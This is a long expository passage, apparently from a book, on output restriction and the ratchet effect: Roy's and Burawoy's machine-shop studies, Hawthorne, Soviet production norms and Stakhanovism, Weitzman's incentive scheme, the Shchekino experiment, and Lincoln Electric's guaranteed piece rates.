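The engineer Stanley Mathewson argued that workers without a union also restricted output, although many executives blamed unions for such limits. His book *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931) collected cases from 105 establishments. He and his helpers took jobs on the shop floor and interviewed other workers, and they found people holding back because they feared rate cuts or expected to run out of work. Some did so at the suggestion of a foreman who did not want head office to see how fast a job could go. Because Mathewson was looking for examples, his book can show that the practice was widespread but not what share of workers took part.

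An output limit also holds only if most workers respect it when they could earn more by breaking it. Under individual piece rates, any later rate cut affects everyone on the job, and a worker who exceeds the limit (a "rate-buster") gains most if he expects to move on soon or cares little about what the others think of him.

The sociologist Melville Dalton studied the backgrounds of rate-busters, the workers who exceeded the group's output limit. He and two colleagues, Orvis Collins and Donald Roy, pooled their factory fieldwork in a 1946 article, and he published a study of the "industrial rate-buster" in 1948. In the shop he knew best, rate-busters tended to come from farms or lower-middle-class families. They were more often Protestant and Republican, saved their money, and spent little time with other workers. The men who kept to the limit were more often the sons of city workers and had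 grown up in groups of boys who distrusted authority.

Dalton's account is plausible, but only a handful of men in his shop were rate-busters. He also met them after they had broken the limit, when their colleagues were already avoiding them, so some of what looked like a solitary temperament may have been a result of that treatment. And a man with savings and few friends at work has less to lose from defying the group, whatever he learned as a child.

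### Quota restriction and goldbricking

Roy's own study is the most detailed account of how piece-rate workers decided when to work hard. In 1944, before he finished his doctorate at the University of Chicago, he needed money and took a job as a drill operator at a nearby metalworking plant. After a month he began taking daily notes, and he kept them for ten months without telling the other operators he was studying them.

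The plant paid by the piece but guaranteed operators 85 cents an hour. Experienced operators told Roy never to turn in work worth more than $1.25 an hour. If he did, they said, the methods department would retime the job and cut its piece rate. Taylor had met the same fear of rate cutting at Midvale, but Roy's coworkers could name the exact hourly figure they thought would trigger a cut.

Roy called holding output to this ceiling "quota restriction". The men did it on well-priced jobs, which they called "gravy". On badly priced jobs, or "stinkers", they slowed down and collected the guarantee if they had no hope of getting near $1.25. Roy called this "goldbricking". The table shows the choice for three imaginary jobs over an eight-hour shift, based on the shop's guarantee and ceiling.

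| Earnings possible at full speed | What the operator does | Pay for the shift | Production time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 an hour | Works slowly and takes the guarantee | $6.80 | Depends on how slowly he works |
| $1.25 an hour | Works at full speed throughout | $10.00 | None |
| $2.00 an hour | Works at full speed for five hours, then stops | $10.00 | 3 hours |

On the first job, working as fast as possible would earn the operator only $1.20 more for the whole shift. On the third, he gives up $6 today to protect the price for every later shift. Only the second job gives him a reason to work hard all day. Roy's record of his own hourly earnings fits this pattern. His earnings clustered around the quota and below the guarantee, with relatively few hours in between.

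Goldbricking was also a way of bargaining. An operator who worked hard enough to make $1.00 an hour on a stinker would have shown that the price was just about workable, whereas poor output gave him grounds to demand a better one. For the same reason, operators hid their normal method from the time-study man by running the machine slowly and adding movements that they planned to drop once he had set the price. Management's records made it seem that nobody could earn much more than $1.25 an hour on the gravy jobs, and that the stinkers were harder than they were.

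The guarantee let operators goldbrick without losing pay, as a comparison with a factory that had none suggests. *Mythologies of Work* (Burawoy and Lukacs, 1985) compared two machine shops with similar technology, one in the United States and the other in Hungary, which it called Banki. The American firm guaranteed operators the pay for 100% of the norm, so someone with a difficult job could take it easy at 70% and lose nothing. At Banki, an operator who produced 50% of the norm got 50% of the pay. People there were always under pressure to reach the norm, and worked at least as intensively as the Americans. The comparison also shows that the guarantee served to protect workers' wages when a norm was set too high.

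### The fix

Operators could not reach the quota on their own. They needed tools from the toolroom, materials from the stock chasers, help from set-up men to prepare the machine, and an inspector's approval before they could run a batch. Most of these people earned an hourly wage and gained nothing when an operator hurried. During Roy's time, higher management made the problem worse with new rules meant to tighten control over tools and timekeeping. The rules required more paperwork for each tool and stopped operators from preparing for the next job while still working on the last.

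In a 1954 article, Roy described how people on the shop floor got around the rules, an arrangement he called "the fix". Toolroom attendants handed out tools early or let operators in to find their own. Inspectors passed work without insisting on every step. Time clerks adjusted the recorded time of an operator's switch from set-up, which was paid by the hour, to piecework, so that he officially started the piecework with some of it already done. Foremen, who had to get the work out, ignored these practices or helped.

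Some of this was gaming, since shifting minutes between two kinds of pay raised an operator's recorded speed without producing anything. But much of the fix made the shop more efficient, because the rules kept machines idle while men queued for tools. In the introduction to Roy's *Un sociologue à l'usine* (2006), a French collection of the papers, the sociologist Jean-Michel Chapoulie stresses that workers broke management's rules to raise production. These could be the same workers who restricted output at other times.

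The alliances were unstable. Operators and inspectors could be openly hostile, then cooperate smoothly once their interests stopped clashing. Operators sometimes quarrelled even with the set-up men, who were usually on their side. An unpopular operator could therefore find the rules applied to him in full.

The fix got around bad rules without showing higher management that they were bad. Each time a toolroom attendant ignored the paperwork, the immediate problem went away, and so did the evidence that the paperwork was causing delays. Higher management could go on believing in its rules or, when it noticed that they weren't working, conclude that it needed stricter ones. The fix also depended on having someone at each point of control who knew the operator and could decide to bend the rules.

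### Making out, thirty years later

Michael Burawoy, another Chicago doctoral student, took a job as a machine operator in South Chicago in 1974. In an interview with Social Science Bites (2016), he described the job as unskilled but officially semi-skilled. When he later read Roy's thesis, details of the company's history seemed familiar, and then he saw that Roy's union branch had the same number as his own. A multinational that Burawoy called Allied had bought Roy's company, so by accident he had studied the same company thirty years after Roy.

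*Manufacturing Consent* (Burawoy, 1979) describes a shop where operators still organised the day around "making out", which meant producing enough above the norm to earn a good bonus. The ceiling was now 140% of the norm, and management left the rate alone as long as nobody handed in more than that. Operators often produced more, but they saved the surplus to hand in later. If the norm was 100 pieces a shift, someone who made 170 on Monday could report 140 and save 30. On Tuesday, with a worn tool and a long wait for materials, he could make 110 and report 140 again.

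Like the Hawthorne wiremen, the operators smoothed the output they reported, but with a more explicit limit, and the concealment worked very well. In Roy's day, time-study men had walked the floor with stopwatches, looking for jobs with generous prices, but operators deceived them easily and foremen resented the disruption. Industrial engineers who studied output records in a distant office had since replaced them. According to Burawoy and Lukacs, norms changed only very rarely and the engineers had little idea which ones were loose. The workers had already removed from the records anything that would have shown them.

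The Hungarian factory had better information for setting norms. Each year its engineers proposed norm cuts, partly by guesswork, and department heads then discussed them with foremen, union officials and the operators. The factory adopted 49% of the proposed cuts in 1981 and 76% in 1984. Because operators helped decide which rates to cut, the loosest tended to be cut first, and norms matched the difficulty of the jobs at least as well as at Allied. The process was less fair to workers with little influence. Women and Roma workers tended to end up with tougher norms than the more skilled men. Consultation can make targets more accurate on average and still pass on the biases of the people consulted.

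Burawoy was less interested in why workers didn't produce more, the question managers and sociologists had always asked, than in why they worked as hard as they did. The guarantee would have let them get by on much less. He argued that making out was a game that broke up a monotonous shift, gave operators small decisions to make, and earned skilled players the respect of the others. He had thought it rather foolish when he arrived, but within months he was caught up in it himself.

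In Burawoy's view, operators who were absorbed in reaching 140% came to accept the rules of the game, including the piece rates, the pace and the company's right to the profits. The game also redirected their anger. Allied had cut auxiliary workers to save money, so operators lost time waiting for truck drivers, inspectors and toolroom attendants, and they blamed whoever kept them waiting more than the managers who had made the cuts. The company thus got both effort and consent, and in return it tolerated operators hiding some of their capacity. Researchers have since applied the idea of work games to other settings, including today's warehouses.

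### Sentiment, self-defence or a game

The Hawthorne researchers interpreted the wiring room very differently. Roethlisberger and Dickson concluded that the men's economic reasons for limiting output did not hold up, because none of them could point to a rate cut he had suffered for producing too much, and company policy was to leave piece rates alone unless the method of manufacture changed. They concluded that the limit really served to protect the group's social life from interference. Elton Mayo, the Harvard professor who led the later Hawthorne research, attributed restriction to a "lower social code" that kept workers from understanding what management was doing. Roethlisberger made a similar point about women at the plant. In a passage quoted by the Harvard Gazette in *Rethinking work beyond the paycheck* (2011), he wrote that their friendships were so rewarding that they often did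 "all sorts of nonlogical things" to belong.

Nobody remembered a rate cut, but that is only weak evidence that the fear was irrational. A limit that works keeps output below the level that would provoke a cut, so the people who keep to it will have no cuts to remember. Even if the piece rate never changes, faster work on a fixed number of orders also means fewer hours or fewer jobs. This was a real concern for the men in the winter of 1931–32. In 1932 the company laid off all five operators in another Hawthorne test room and replaced them with more senior workers.

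Hawthorne's data also suggest that workers there responded to pay. In one experiment the researchers took five women out of a large group pay plan and based their pay on the output of the five alone, so each woman's effort had a much larger effect on her own wages. Franke and Kaul calculate that output rose by 12.6% and fell back when the old plan returned. They also reanalysed the main experiment, on five women assembling relays, and attributed about 90% of the variation in output to measurable factors, chiefly the replacement of two women whom management considered uncooperative, the Depression and the quality of the materials. That left little for friendlier supervision to explain. But with only 23 periods and a dozen possible causes, a close fit would have been easy to find. They did not analyse the wiring room.

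In his thesis, Roy criticized Mayo for seeing workers as recalcitrant and management's remedies as good. The operators Roy knew calculated constantly, and they kept to the quota because they expected higher earnings to lead to lower piece rates. The evidence for this motive is even stronger at Allied. The ceiling there was at the point where rate cutting began, and workers produced above it and hid the surplus. They would have had no reason to do this if the group simply disapproved of hard work.

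Self-defence doesn't explain why one clique in the wiring room produced less than another when both faced the same employer, however, or why the men were so hard on an inspector who took his position seriously. It also doesn't explain how a limit survives when each worker would gain by exceeding it. Group pressure does much to explain that. The nicknames and the blows on the arm deterred men who were tempted to exceed the limit, and deterring a man is sensible if his higher output would hurt them all. The researchers were right that the group held the limit in place, but they had much weaker grounds for taking this as proof that the limit had no economic purpose.

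Roy doubted that money was the only motive. In a 1953 article he described making the quota as a race against the clock that relieved boredom and tiredness, and gave a man something to be proud of at the end of a shift. Burawoy adopted this idea and claimed that the game also secured workers' consent. Roy's idea seems to me to explain why operators worked so fast below the ceiling, and it is compatible with their stopping at the ceiling for fear of a rate cut.

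The claim about consent is harder to test. An operator who plays hard may accept the rules, or may want the bonus and see no way to change them. The Hungarian operators worked just as intensively under a plain piece rate with no guarantee, so a firm can get effort by putting wages at risk. Burawoy also thought that a game holds people's interest only while the result is uncertain but within reach. Casas González (2025) found otherwise at a German electronics manufacturer between 2017 and 2019, where workers tried very hard to meet targets they could not realistically reach, and organised themselves informally to do so.

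The game gave Allied steady output and few disputes over rates, but it also left machines idle once operators had made out, and produced norms that the company's own engineers could not assess. If workers had trusted management not to cut rates, they might have put in the same effort without the concealment.

### Fourteen men and one firm

This evidence comes from very few people. The wiring room study covered fourteen men for about six months. Roy's shop employed just over a hundred people, and he worked the evening shift, when fewer supervisors were around. Burawoy studied the same company in a later period, and he got his job there with help from a close relation who managed the engineering department. Roy and Burawoy both relied heavily on their own experience at the machine.

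The periods were unusual too. Chapoulie complains that almost everyone who cites Roy, apart from Burawoy, ignores the war. Between 1939 and 1944, Roy's plant grew from about 750 employees to 4,000. The federal government controlled wages, labour was scarce, and the company hardly dismissed anyone, so an operator could deliberately work slowly with little risk. He could not easily leave for a better employer, because changing jobs required an official certificate that took sixty days to obtain. In the laboratory, competition for workers almost eliminated the ratchet effect, but the wartime rules on wages and changing jobs suppressed that competition.

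The wiremen were in the opposite position, with jobs disappearing around them, and they also restricted output. Neither a shortage of labour nor a shortage of work is therefore probably necessary for such limits to form. Chapoulie warns against applying Roy's detailed findings to other workers at other times, but he thinks it is easier to generalise about the various ways workers resisted management's plans. The historian Aimée Moutet found many of the same forms of resistance in French engineering works between the wars.

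## Soviet production norms: targets raised by the last result

The machine operators Donald Roy worked beside hid their capacity from their company's methods department. Soviet factory managers also hid capacity, because they too had targets. From 1928 the government ran industry through five-year plans. Central planners gave each enterprise an output target, and its managers earned a bonus for reaching it. Most workers earned piece rates and had a personal norm for each shift or month.

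### Why planners started from last year's figure

A planned economy can't easily do without targets. A tractor factory needs steel from a mill it does not control, and somebody has to know months ahead how much is coming. Weitzman points out in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that a shortage of such goods can be a disaster, while an unexpected surplus is practically worthless.

The planners knew less about a factory than its managers did. They needed expert assessors to estimate its capacity independently, and the factory would dispute the result. But last year's output was already in the files and proved that the factory could make at least that much. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, note that planners typically revise their incentive schemes over time to use the information in a firm's performance.

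Managers therefore had two reasons to mislead the planners. Before the planners set a target, a manager gained by understating what the factory could do. Afterward, he gained by not exceeding the target by much, since the next one would start from whatever he produced. The second motive is the ratchet effect that Frederick Taylor found among his machinists, but at the level of a factory rather than an individual worker.

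Norms for workers often had a similar basis. *The Shchekino Method* (Nealy, 2025) describes two kinds. The older and more widespread "experimental-statistical" norms were based on accounting data and assumptions about how long a whole task took. "Technically substantiated" norms required a detailed analysis of the work and its conditions, much like Taylor's time study. Between the wars, officials tried to replace the first kind with the second, but failed amid bureaucratic infighting, primitive equipment and the chaos of rapid urbanisation.

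A worker who met the norm earned a basic wage, plus progressively higher piece rates for output above it. Suppose the norm is 100 pieces at 1 rouble each, the next ten pieces pay 1.50 roubles each, and the ten after that pay 2 roubles each. A worker who makes 120 pieces earns 135 roubles. If the factory raises the norm to 120 and leaves the basic wage at 100 roubles, the same output earns 100 roubles, a pay cut of 26%.

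The arrangement was also expensive to run. The historian Donald Filtzer describes a machinist in the 1930s who completed 1,424 pieces of work in one month, covering 484 tasks, each with its own rate. Calculating his pay of 1,389 roubles took 2,885 documents and some 8,500 signatures, and cost the factory another 309 roubles. With that many rates for one worker, the factory probably could not have kept them all accurate.

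### Stakhanov's 102 tons

On the night of 30–31 August 1935, Aleksei Stakhanov, a miner in the Donets coal basin, cut 102 tons of coal in one shift, against a norm of seven. *Along Came Stakhanov* (Kunitz, 1936), a pamphlet published in Moscow, presented this as an enthusiastic worker's revolt against outdated "technical norms".

A miner normally had to stop cutting to put up timber props that kept the roof from falling, but that night two other men did the propping while Stakhanov only cut. Divided among the three of them, the coal comes to 34 tons each, still almost five times the norm but a third of the published figure. Russian Life's *Did Stakhanov Act Alone?* (2015) reports that the mine's party organiser and the editor of the company newspaper went down with him, which suggests that someone expected a story.

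Dividing the work this way was a real improvement, but the norm counted tons per cutter, so the gain looked like one man's achievement. The norm probably had some slack too. *The Stakhanovist Movement* (Markin, 1936), a critical account that Leon Trotsky's son Lev Sedov wrote under a pen name, put the best average in Europe at about ten tons a shift, compared with six or seven at Stakhanov's mine.

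The Communist Party turned the record into a movement. Workers who set records or showed mastery of their jobs were named Stakhanovites, and their earnings rose enormously under progressive piece rates. The most celebrated also got cars and comfortable apartments and attended a conference in the Kremlin. *Western Studies of Soviet Labour during the Thirties* (Van Rossum, 1990) reviews research on the period, including a book in which the historian Lewis Siegelbaum argues that the movement had no master plan. Local officials organised the first record, and Pravda and the ministry for heavy industry took about a week to react. Within a year a third of industrial workers were taking part.

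The Soviet authorities raised output norms in early 1936. Stakhanovites were state-backed rate-busters, and some of their colleagues insulted and sometimes attacked them, much as the Hawthorne wiremen treated a "Speed King". But Siegelbaum, in *Year of the Stakhanovite*, notes that the abuse began before the norms went up. It came from workers who lacked the best conditions and were struggling to meet the existing norms. They may have expected the increase, but they also resented the special conditions that managers gave record-setters, which disrupted production and caused supply bottlenecks.

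Foremen and engineers saw this disruption, but saying so was dangerous because the authorities accused many of them of sabotage when the movement failed to deliver what it had promised. During the purges of 1936–38, officials could treat any failure by a manager as deliberate "wrecking". The people best placed to report that a norm was unworkable thus had strong reasons to keep quiet and deal with the problem privately. Siegelbaum disputes the older view that the movement significantly increased production.

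### Hidden capacity, the giant nail and storming

Much of what is known about how managers coped comes from Joseph Berliner's interviews with Soviet émigrés for his book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. Interviewees described managers in the 1930s and 1940s who hoarded machines, labour and materials and employed agents called *tolkachi* to get supplies through personal connections. The émigrés may have remembered the system at its worst. Managers also had reason to hoard even without the ratchet, because supplies were so unreliable that any prudent manager would have kept some in reserve. We therefore can't tell from the interviews how much capacity managers hid to keep their targets down.

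Managers also avoided beating a target by a conspicuous margin. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) treats this as a choice between a bigger reward now and harder targets later. Suppose a manager earns 1 rouble for each unit above target, and planners raise the next target by half of any excess. If he makes one more unit this year and then returns to his usual output, he gains 1 rouble now. But next year's target is half a unit higher than it would have been, the following year's a quarter higher, and the one after that an eighth, so he loses 50 kopecks, then 25, then 12½. Over time, the losses add up to the whole rouble.

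A manager who discounts the future by 10% a year would value that unit at about 17 kopecks. If he expects to change jobs soon and discounts by 50% a year, he would value it at 50 kopecks. Frequent transfers would therefore have weakened the ratchet.

Many schemes added a fixed bonus for reaching the target. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in Soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, analyses this arrangement. A manager who narrowly missed the target lost the bonus, so the safest result was slightly above target. Weitzman's 1976 article suggests that a manager who could not reach the target anyway might be tempted to fail badly to get an easier one next time.

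The most famous example of a distorted Soviet target is a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which showed a factory that had met its target for nails, measured by weight, by making one gigantic nail. There is no record of a factory that did this, but the cartoon exaggerated a real problem. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output in tons. The managers Berliner studied neglected what customers needed in favour of products that were easy to make, and factories put off introducing new products because it was easier to exceed a target with a familiar one.

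"Storming", or *shturmovshchina*, was a rush to meet the monthly target in the last days of the month. Materials often arrived late, so factories produced little in the first weeks. Workers then put in long hours, using substitute materials and improvised tools if they had to, and many of the products were poor. They began the next month exhausted and again short of materials. Late deliveries would have caused some rushing under any pay system, but bonuses depended on the monthly total, so managers gained more by finishing poor goods before the month ended than by finishing good ones a few days later.

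Factory managers often shielded workers from the norms they were supposed to enforce. Labour was scarce from 1930, when the number of people leaving industrial jobs was 152% of the average workforce. In Filtzer's account, which van Rossum summarises, managers had to tolerate lateness and slack work, and adjusted norms and wages to protect workers from official campaigns to speed up production. They also inflated the output figures of workers on hourly pay to get them their bonuses. Van Rossum values Filtzer's evidence but thinks he generalises from it too easily, for instance by treating chatting and reading the newspaper at work as workers' control over production.

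### The wage reform of 1956–62

By the mid-1950s the norms were so low that workers across Soviet industry produced an average of 169% of them, and workers in engineering commonly doubled their basic pay through bonuses. The authorities had lowered the norms during the Second World War so that inexperienced recruits could meet them. Managers then had little reason to raise them, because easy norms helped to attract and keep workers.

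The reform raised basic wages for the lowest paid, so that people would depend less on exceeding the norm. It also raised the norms, by 65% in engineering, and largely abolished progressive piece rates. Workers who exceeded a norm now got either a one-off bonus or a capped one, with the cap in engineering set at 20% of normal earnings. The reform also cut the number of wage scales. It moved some workers, such as equipment repairers, to hourly pay, largely for safety reasons. In terms of the multitask model, the government weakened the incentive for quantity in jobs where haste could do a lot of unmeasured damage.

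| | Before the reform | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on piece rates | 75% (1956) | 60.5% (August 1962) |
| Average output as a share of the norm | 169% | 120% (October 1963) |

If output per worker had not changed, the fall from 169% to 120% would mean that norms rose by about 41%. Output did grow, so the actual increase in norms was probably larger. Some workers could no longer keep up. In coal mining, 31.4% of workers now produced no more than their norm, compared with 5.1% in iron and steel.

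On paper the norms were more realistic, but managers still needed workers and had monthly targets to meet. Mine managers went on adjusting quotas and rates to protect earnings. At one factory about 30 machine tools stood idle because the new scales put their operators in a low pay grade and nobody would take the jobs. Filtzer blames the wider system for the reform's failure to create stable incentives. Because supplies were irregular and work was rushed at the end of each month, managers needed discretionary money to persuade people to stay late, regardless of the official pay scale.

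### A bonus for an honest target

In 1971 the government tried to get better information from enterprises by letting them choose their own targets. Planners first proposed a target and a bonus fund for meeting it. The enterprise could choose a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus rose or fell accordingly. After production, it received an extra bonus for output above the chosen target and paid a penalty for any shortfall.

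Weitzman found that such a scheme rewards honesty when an enterprise earns more for a unit it promises in advance than for one it delivers unexpectedly, and loses even more for each unit it falls short. Suppose the scheme pays 2 for each unit of the chosen target and 1 for each unit above it, and deducts 3 for each unit short. A plant that knows it can make exactly 100 units then earns the most by choosing 100 as its target.

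| Target the plant chooses | Bonus for the target | Adjustment after making 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

If the plant understates its capacity by one unit, it loses the bonus of 2 for promised output and gets only 1 for producing the extra unit. If it overstates by one unit, it gains 2 for the promise and loses 3 for the shortfall. Either mistake leaves it worse off by 1 per unit, so it earns the most by reporting its true capacity. Soviet regulations set the reward for output above the promise at least 30% below the rate for promised output, and the penalty for a shortfall at least 30% above that rate.

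Managers rarely know exactly how much their plant will be able to make. Weitzman showed that the plant's best target is then one it will meet with a probability equal to the penalty rate minus the target rate, divided by the penalty rate minus the rate for surprise output. With the rates above, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, so the plant names its median forecast. Raising the penalty to 5 makes it (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or three-quarters, so the plant names a lower figure. Planners could therefore choose how cautious the targets would be. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a shortage did to other factories, but Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

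This reasoning covers a single period. Suppose instead that the planners start with a tentative target of 80, worth 160. Each year after that, they set the tentative target to the one the plant chose the year before, and it is still worth 160. The plant can make 100 every year.

| Year | Chooses 100, makes 100 | Chooses 80, makes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 180 |
| 3 | 160 | 180 |
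| Total | 520 | 540 |

The honest plant gains 20 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year, because it no longer gets anything extra for the 20 units it revealed. Planners would presumably notice a plant that promised 80 and made 100 every year. But if they based the next target on output, the plant would again have a reason to hold back output.

The scheme's designers addressed this by fixing the terms for a whole five-year plan. In the example, an honest manager then earns 20 more a year for five years and 20 less a year during the next plan, and so would have to stay more than ten years to end up worse off. Weitzman thought the delay made the problem considerably less acute. But the delay depended on planners keeping to the terms, and the instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations. Officials had also adjusted earlier schemes to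 even out bonuses between enterprises.

Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, soon began to analyse the case in which future tentative targets depend on past performance. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that letting enterprises choose their targets failed in practice because planners raised the next target. This is plausible, but the slides include no data from enterprises to support it.

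### A wage fund frozen for three years

A few years earlier, the government had tested a simpler promise at a chemical plant in Shchekino, a town south of Moscow. A Soviet factory's wage fund normally depended on the size of its workforce, so a manager who admitted he could do without 100 workers would lose the money for their wages. In 1967 the authorities agreed to leave Shchekino's fund unchanged from 1968 to 1970. The plant could spend the savings on higher pay for workers who took on extra duties and on local development.

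Within four years the plant had cut 1,039 of its 6,800 jobs, and its director reported that labour productivity had risen by 226%. According to Nealy's archival figures, lost working time fell from 1,276 hours a day in 1966 to 363 in 1970. The plant most often cut jobs by combining them. Electricians in the water supply shop, for example, also worked as drivers. In the methanol shop, the workers themselves pointed out that if everyone learned to run several control panels, the shop would need eight fewer people.

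Workers can make such suggestions more freely if they won't lose their livelihoods. Soviet law guaranteed them work, and the plant moved 501 of the displaced workers into vacant positions and sent 220 to a new factory nearby. The productivity figure is less convincing than the job cuts, because the director had a strong incentive to report success and the plant was installing new equipment during the same period. The experiment is also weak evidence about piece rates, since most of the plant's workers were on hourly pay and several thousand had no norms when it began.

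By the mid-1980s the authorities had extended the Shchekino method to about 11,000 enterprises with more than 21 million workers, but they did not always include the promise. In the early 1970s, several dozen factories in one branch of engineering replaced the frozen wage fund, the method's central element, with coefficients based on labour norms.

### Managers and planners in the laboratory

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in China with students and with managers who had dealt with real planners (*Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, 1999). Some participants played firms and others played planners who set targets. The experimenters assigned each firm high or low productivity, so they could see whether productive firms hid their capacity. A productive firm could earn more in the first period by producing a lot, but that would reveal its productivity and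 lead to a harder target in the second.

If everyone calculates correctly, the game ends in what economists call a pooling equilibrium, in which productive firms imitate unproductive ones and the planner can't tell them apart. Players moved towards this outcome only gradually and never fully reached it. The pattern was similar for students and managers, for ordinary and higher stakes, and whether or not the instructions mentioned planners and firms. People seem to learn to hide capacity through experience, and Soviet managers had years to do so.

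An earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), which Cardella and Depew describe, found little sign of a ratchet. Most of the productive players revealed how productive they were straight away, but they had little reason to hide it because the players who set the quotas seldom raised them in response. The ratchet depends on how planners respond to good results as well as on how cunning managers are.

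In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that competition almost removed the ratchet effect. Soviet enterprises also lacked this competition, because they could not switch to a different planner. Their workers could move to other factories, however, and in the 1930s huge numbers did. This may be why managers kept easing workers' norms while planners kept raising the enterprises' targets.

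## Lincoln Electric: a promise not to cut the piece rate

Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc-welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, adopted piecework in 1914 on the understanding that it would not cut the rates. It still has that policy, whereas the Soviet government froze the Shchekino plant's wage fund for three years. James Lincoln, the founder's younger brother, took charge of the company in 1914 with no manufacturing experience, and asked each department to elect a man to advise him. In Fortune's *Mr. Lincoln’s formula* (1944), he says that a worker treated as a commodity "knows 10,000 ways to slow that job down" without his boss noticing.

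### The parts of the system

Time-study men who had worked in the factory set each rate so that a worker at an ordinary pace earned about the local hourly wage. The company could then change the rate only if the job changed. Sharplin, Schuler and Werner (2018), in *The Lincoln Electric Company*, add that the change has to come from someone other than the worker doing the job. A machinist who finds a quicker method therefore keeps the old rate and the whole gain. Two men on a temporary assembly job built a gadget that let them finish six weeks' work in two, and earned $4 an hour when average basic earnings in the factory were $1. Unlike the employers Frederick Taylor described, Lincoln sets no cap on earnings, according to strategy+business' *The Enduring Management Wisdom of Lincoln*.

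Some rates were too hard from the start. In the 1940s a worker could challenge a rate, and a time-study man then had to do the job for a day. The rate he achieved became the new one. This exposed impossible targets, although a pace that someone can keep up for a day may be too fast for a year. Management still did the timing, unlike at the NUMMI car plant, where assembly workers later timed their own jobs. Rates also remained uneven. In an interview that seems to date from the 1980s, a drill-press operator who made at least 25 different parts said that some paid better than others and that his supervisor decided which he got. Donald Roy's shop had the same mixture of well-paid "gravy" jobs and badly paid "stinkers", but an operator at Lincoln had less reason to hide how much he could earn on the better jobs.

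To discourage careless work, Lincoln traces each warranty claim to the employee whose work caused the defect. That employee may lose points on a performance rating or have to work unpaid to cover the repair. Sharplin and colleagues put the cost of product failures after sale at 0.04% of revenue. In the multitask model's terms, tracing defects lets the employer measure care as well as output. Tracing works best where one person makes a whole component, as many of Lincoln's operators do, and where customers report faults. If many people have handled a product, the company may blame the wrong one.

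Each December the company also shares part of its profits with workers. Supervisors rate workers twice a year on quality, dependability, output, and ideas and cooperation. The output rating covers a worker's "willingness not to hold back". Each supervisor's ratings must average 100, and a worker's bonus is proportional to his rating. If the bonus pool equals 80% of wages, someone rated 95 gets a bonus of 76% of his annual wages.

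The ratings reward work that a piece rate leaves out, such as showing a colleague a better method. But the bonus is a percentage of wages, so it also strengthens the incentive for speed. In this example, each extra dollar of piecework adds about 76 cents to the December bonus. Because the ratings must meet a required average, one person's high rating lowers somebody else's. A supervisor with as many as 100 workers sees little of any of them, which makes it hard to judge cooperation fairly. *A $12 billion manufacturing powerhouse has avoided layoffs for 70 years* (Colvin, 2023) reports that employees complained about favouritism on job sites.

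The elected Advisory Board lets workers raise such problems with top managers, who promise an answer by the next meeting. The working week fell from 55 hours to 50 in the board's first year, and the board later proposed the annual bonus. The board can only make recommendations, and George Willis, a former chief executive, said management would reject any it thought bad for the company. The board used to meet every two weeks and now meets every four to six. At a recent meeting, workers complained that a broken lunchroom microwave was costing them production time, and the company quickly brought in another.

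Even with a guaranteed piece rate, fast workers can run out of work, as the men at Hawthorne had good reason to fear. Lincoln therefore began guaranteeing employment on a trial basis in 1951 and made the guarantee official in 1958. It promised at least 30 hours a week to workers with two years' service, a requirement since raised to three. In return, workers accept transfers, shorter hours in slumps and compulsory overtime in booms. When sales fell 32% in 1982, the company cut most of its hourly workers to 30 hours for a time. Many complained, but the company laid nobody off.

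### Earnings, output and turnover

The table gives average pay for each year, not adjusted for inflation. It draws on Fortune, a history of Cleveland from Case Western Reserve University, Colvin, and Frank Koller, who wrote a book about the company.

| Year | Average bonus | Average earnings, including bonus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | None | $1,250 | Fortune |
| 1943 | More than basic pay | $5,539 | Fortune |
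| 1981 | $22,008 | – | Case Western Reserve University |
| 1993 | $20,553 | – | Case Western Reserve University |
| 2013 | $33,029 | $81,366 | Koller |
| 2022 | $37,500 | $93,470 | Colvin |

Sales per worker rose from $8,371 in 1933 to more than $27,000 in 1943, even though the company roughly halved its prices. Wages were 20.7% of sales in 1942, compared with 39% at General Electric, a much larger rival with a more complicated product range. Effort doesn't explain all of the improvement. Business was near its Depression low in 1933, and demand for welding then grew rapidly. Making a ton of one common type of welding electrode took 70 hours of labour in 1929 but only two in 1944, mainly because of faster machines.

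Turnover was less than 1% a month in the 1960s, according to Colvin. Sharplin and colleagues give a figure of under 4%, apparently per year, for workers with at least 18 months in their jobs. Their figure excludes newcomers, who were the most likely to leave.

There is less direct evidence on soldiering. Visitors saw people working intently with hardly any supervision. An accounting clerk said that elsewhere someone might tell a fast worker to slow down, while at Lincoln "you are encouraged, not discouraged". But these accounts come from visits and interviews, whereas Roy spent months working at the machines.

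### Why workers have to believe the promise

Western Electric had much the same rule at Hawthorne, and the wiremen limited their output anyway. Lincoln's managers could also get around the rule by making a trivial change to a job and calling it a new method, or by keeping the rate and paying a smaller bonus, since Lincoln Electric says the bonus is at the discretion of its board of directors.

Economists usually explain that an employer would keep such a promise because it will be dealing with the same workers for years. The machinist in the earlier example makes 20 pieces a day when he holds back and 30 when he doesn't, at 10 cents each. If each piece is worth 14 cents to the employer after materials, the employer makes $1.20 a day from his work at full speed. Cutting the rate to 6⅔ cents raises this to $2.20. If the machinist takes 60 working days to react, the employer gains $60 from the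 cut.

He then slows down to 20 pieces, and the employer has to restore the old rate to keep him from leaving. The employer now makes 80 cents a day, 40 cents less than before the cut, so the $60 is gone after another 150 working days. After that, the employer loses about $100 a year. An employer who expects to be in business for years is therefore better off leaving the rate alone.

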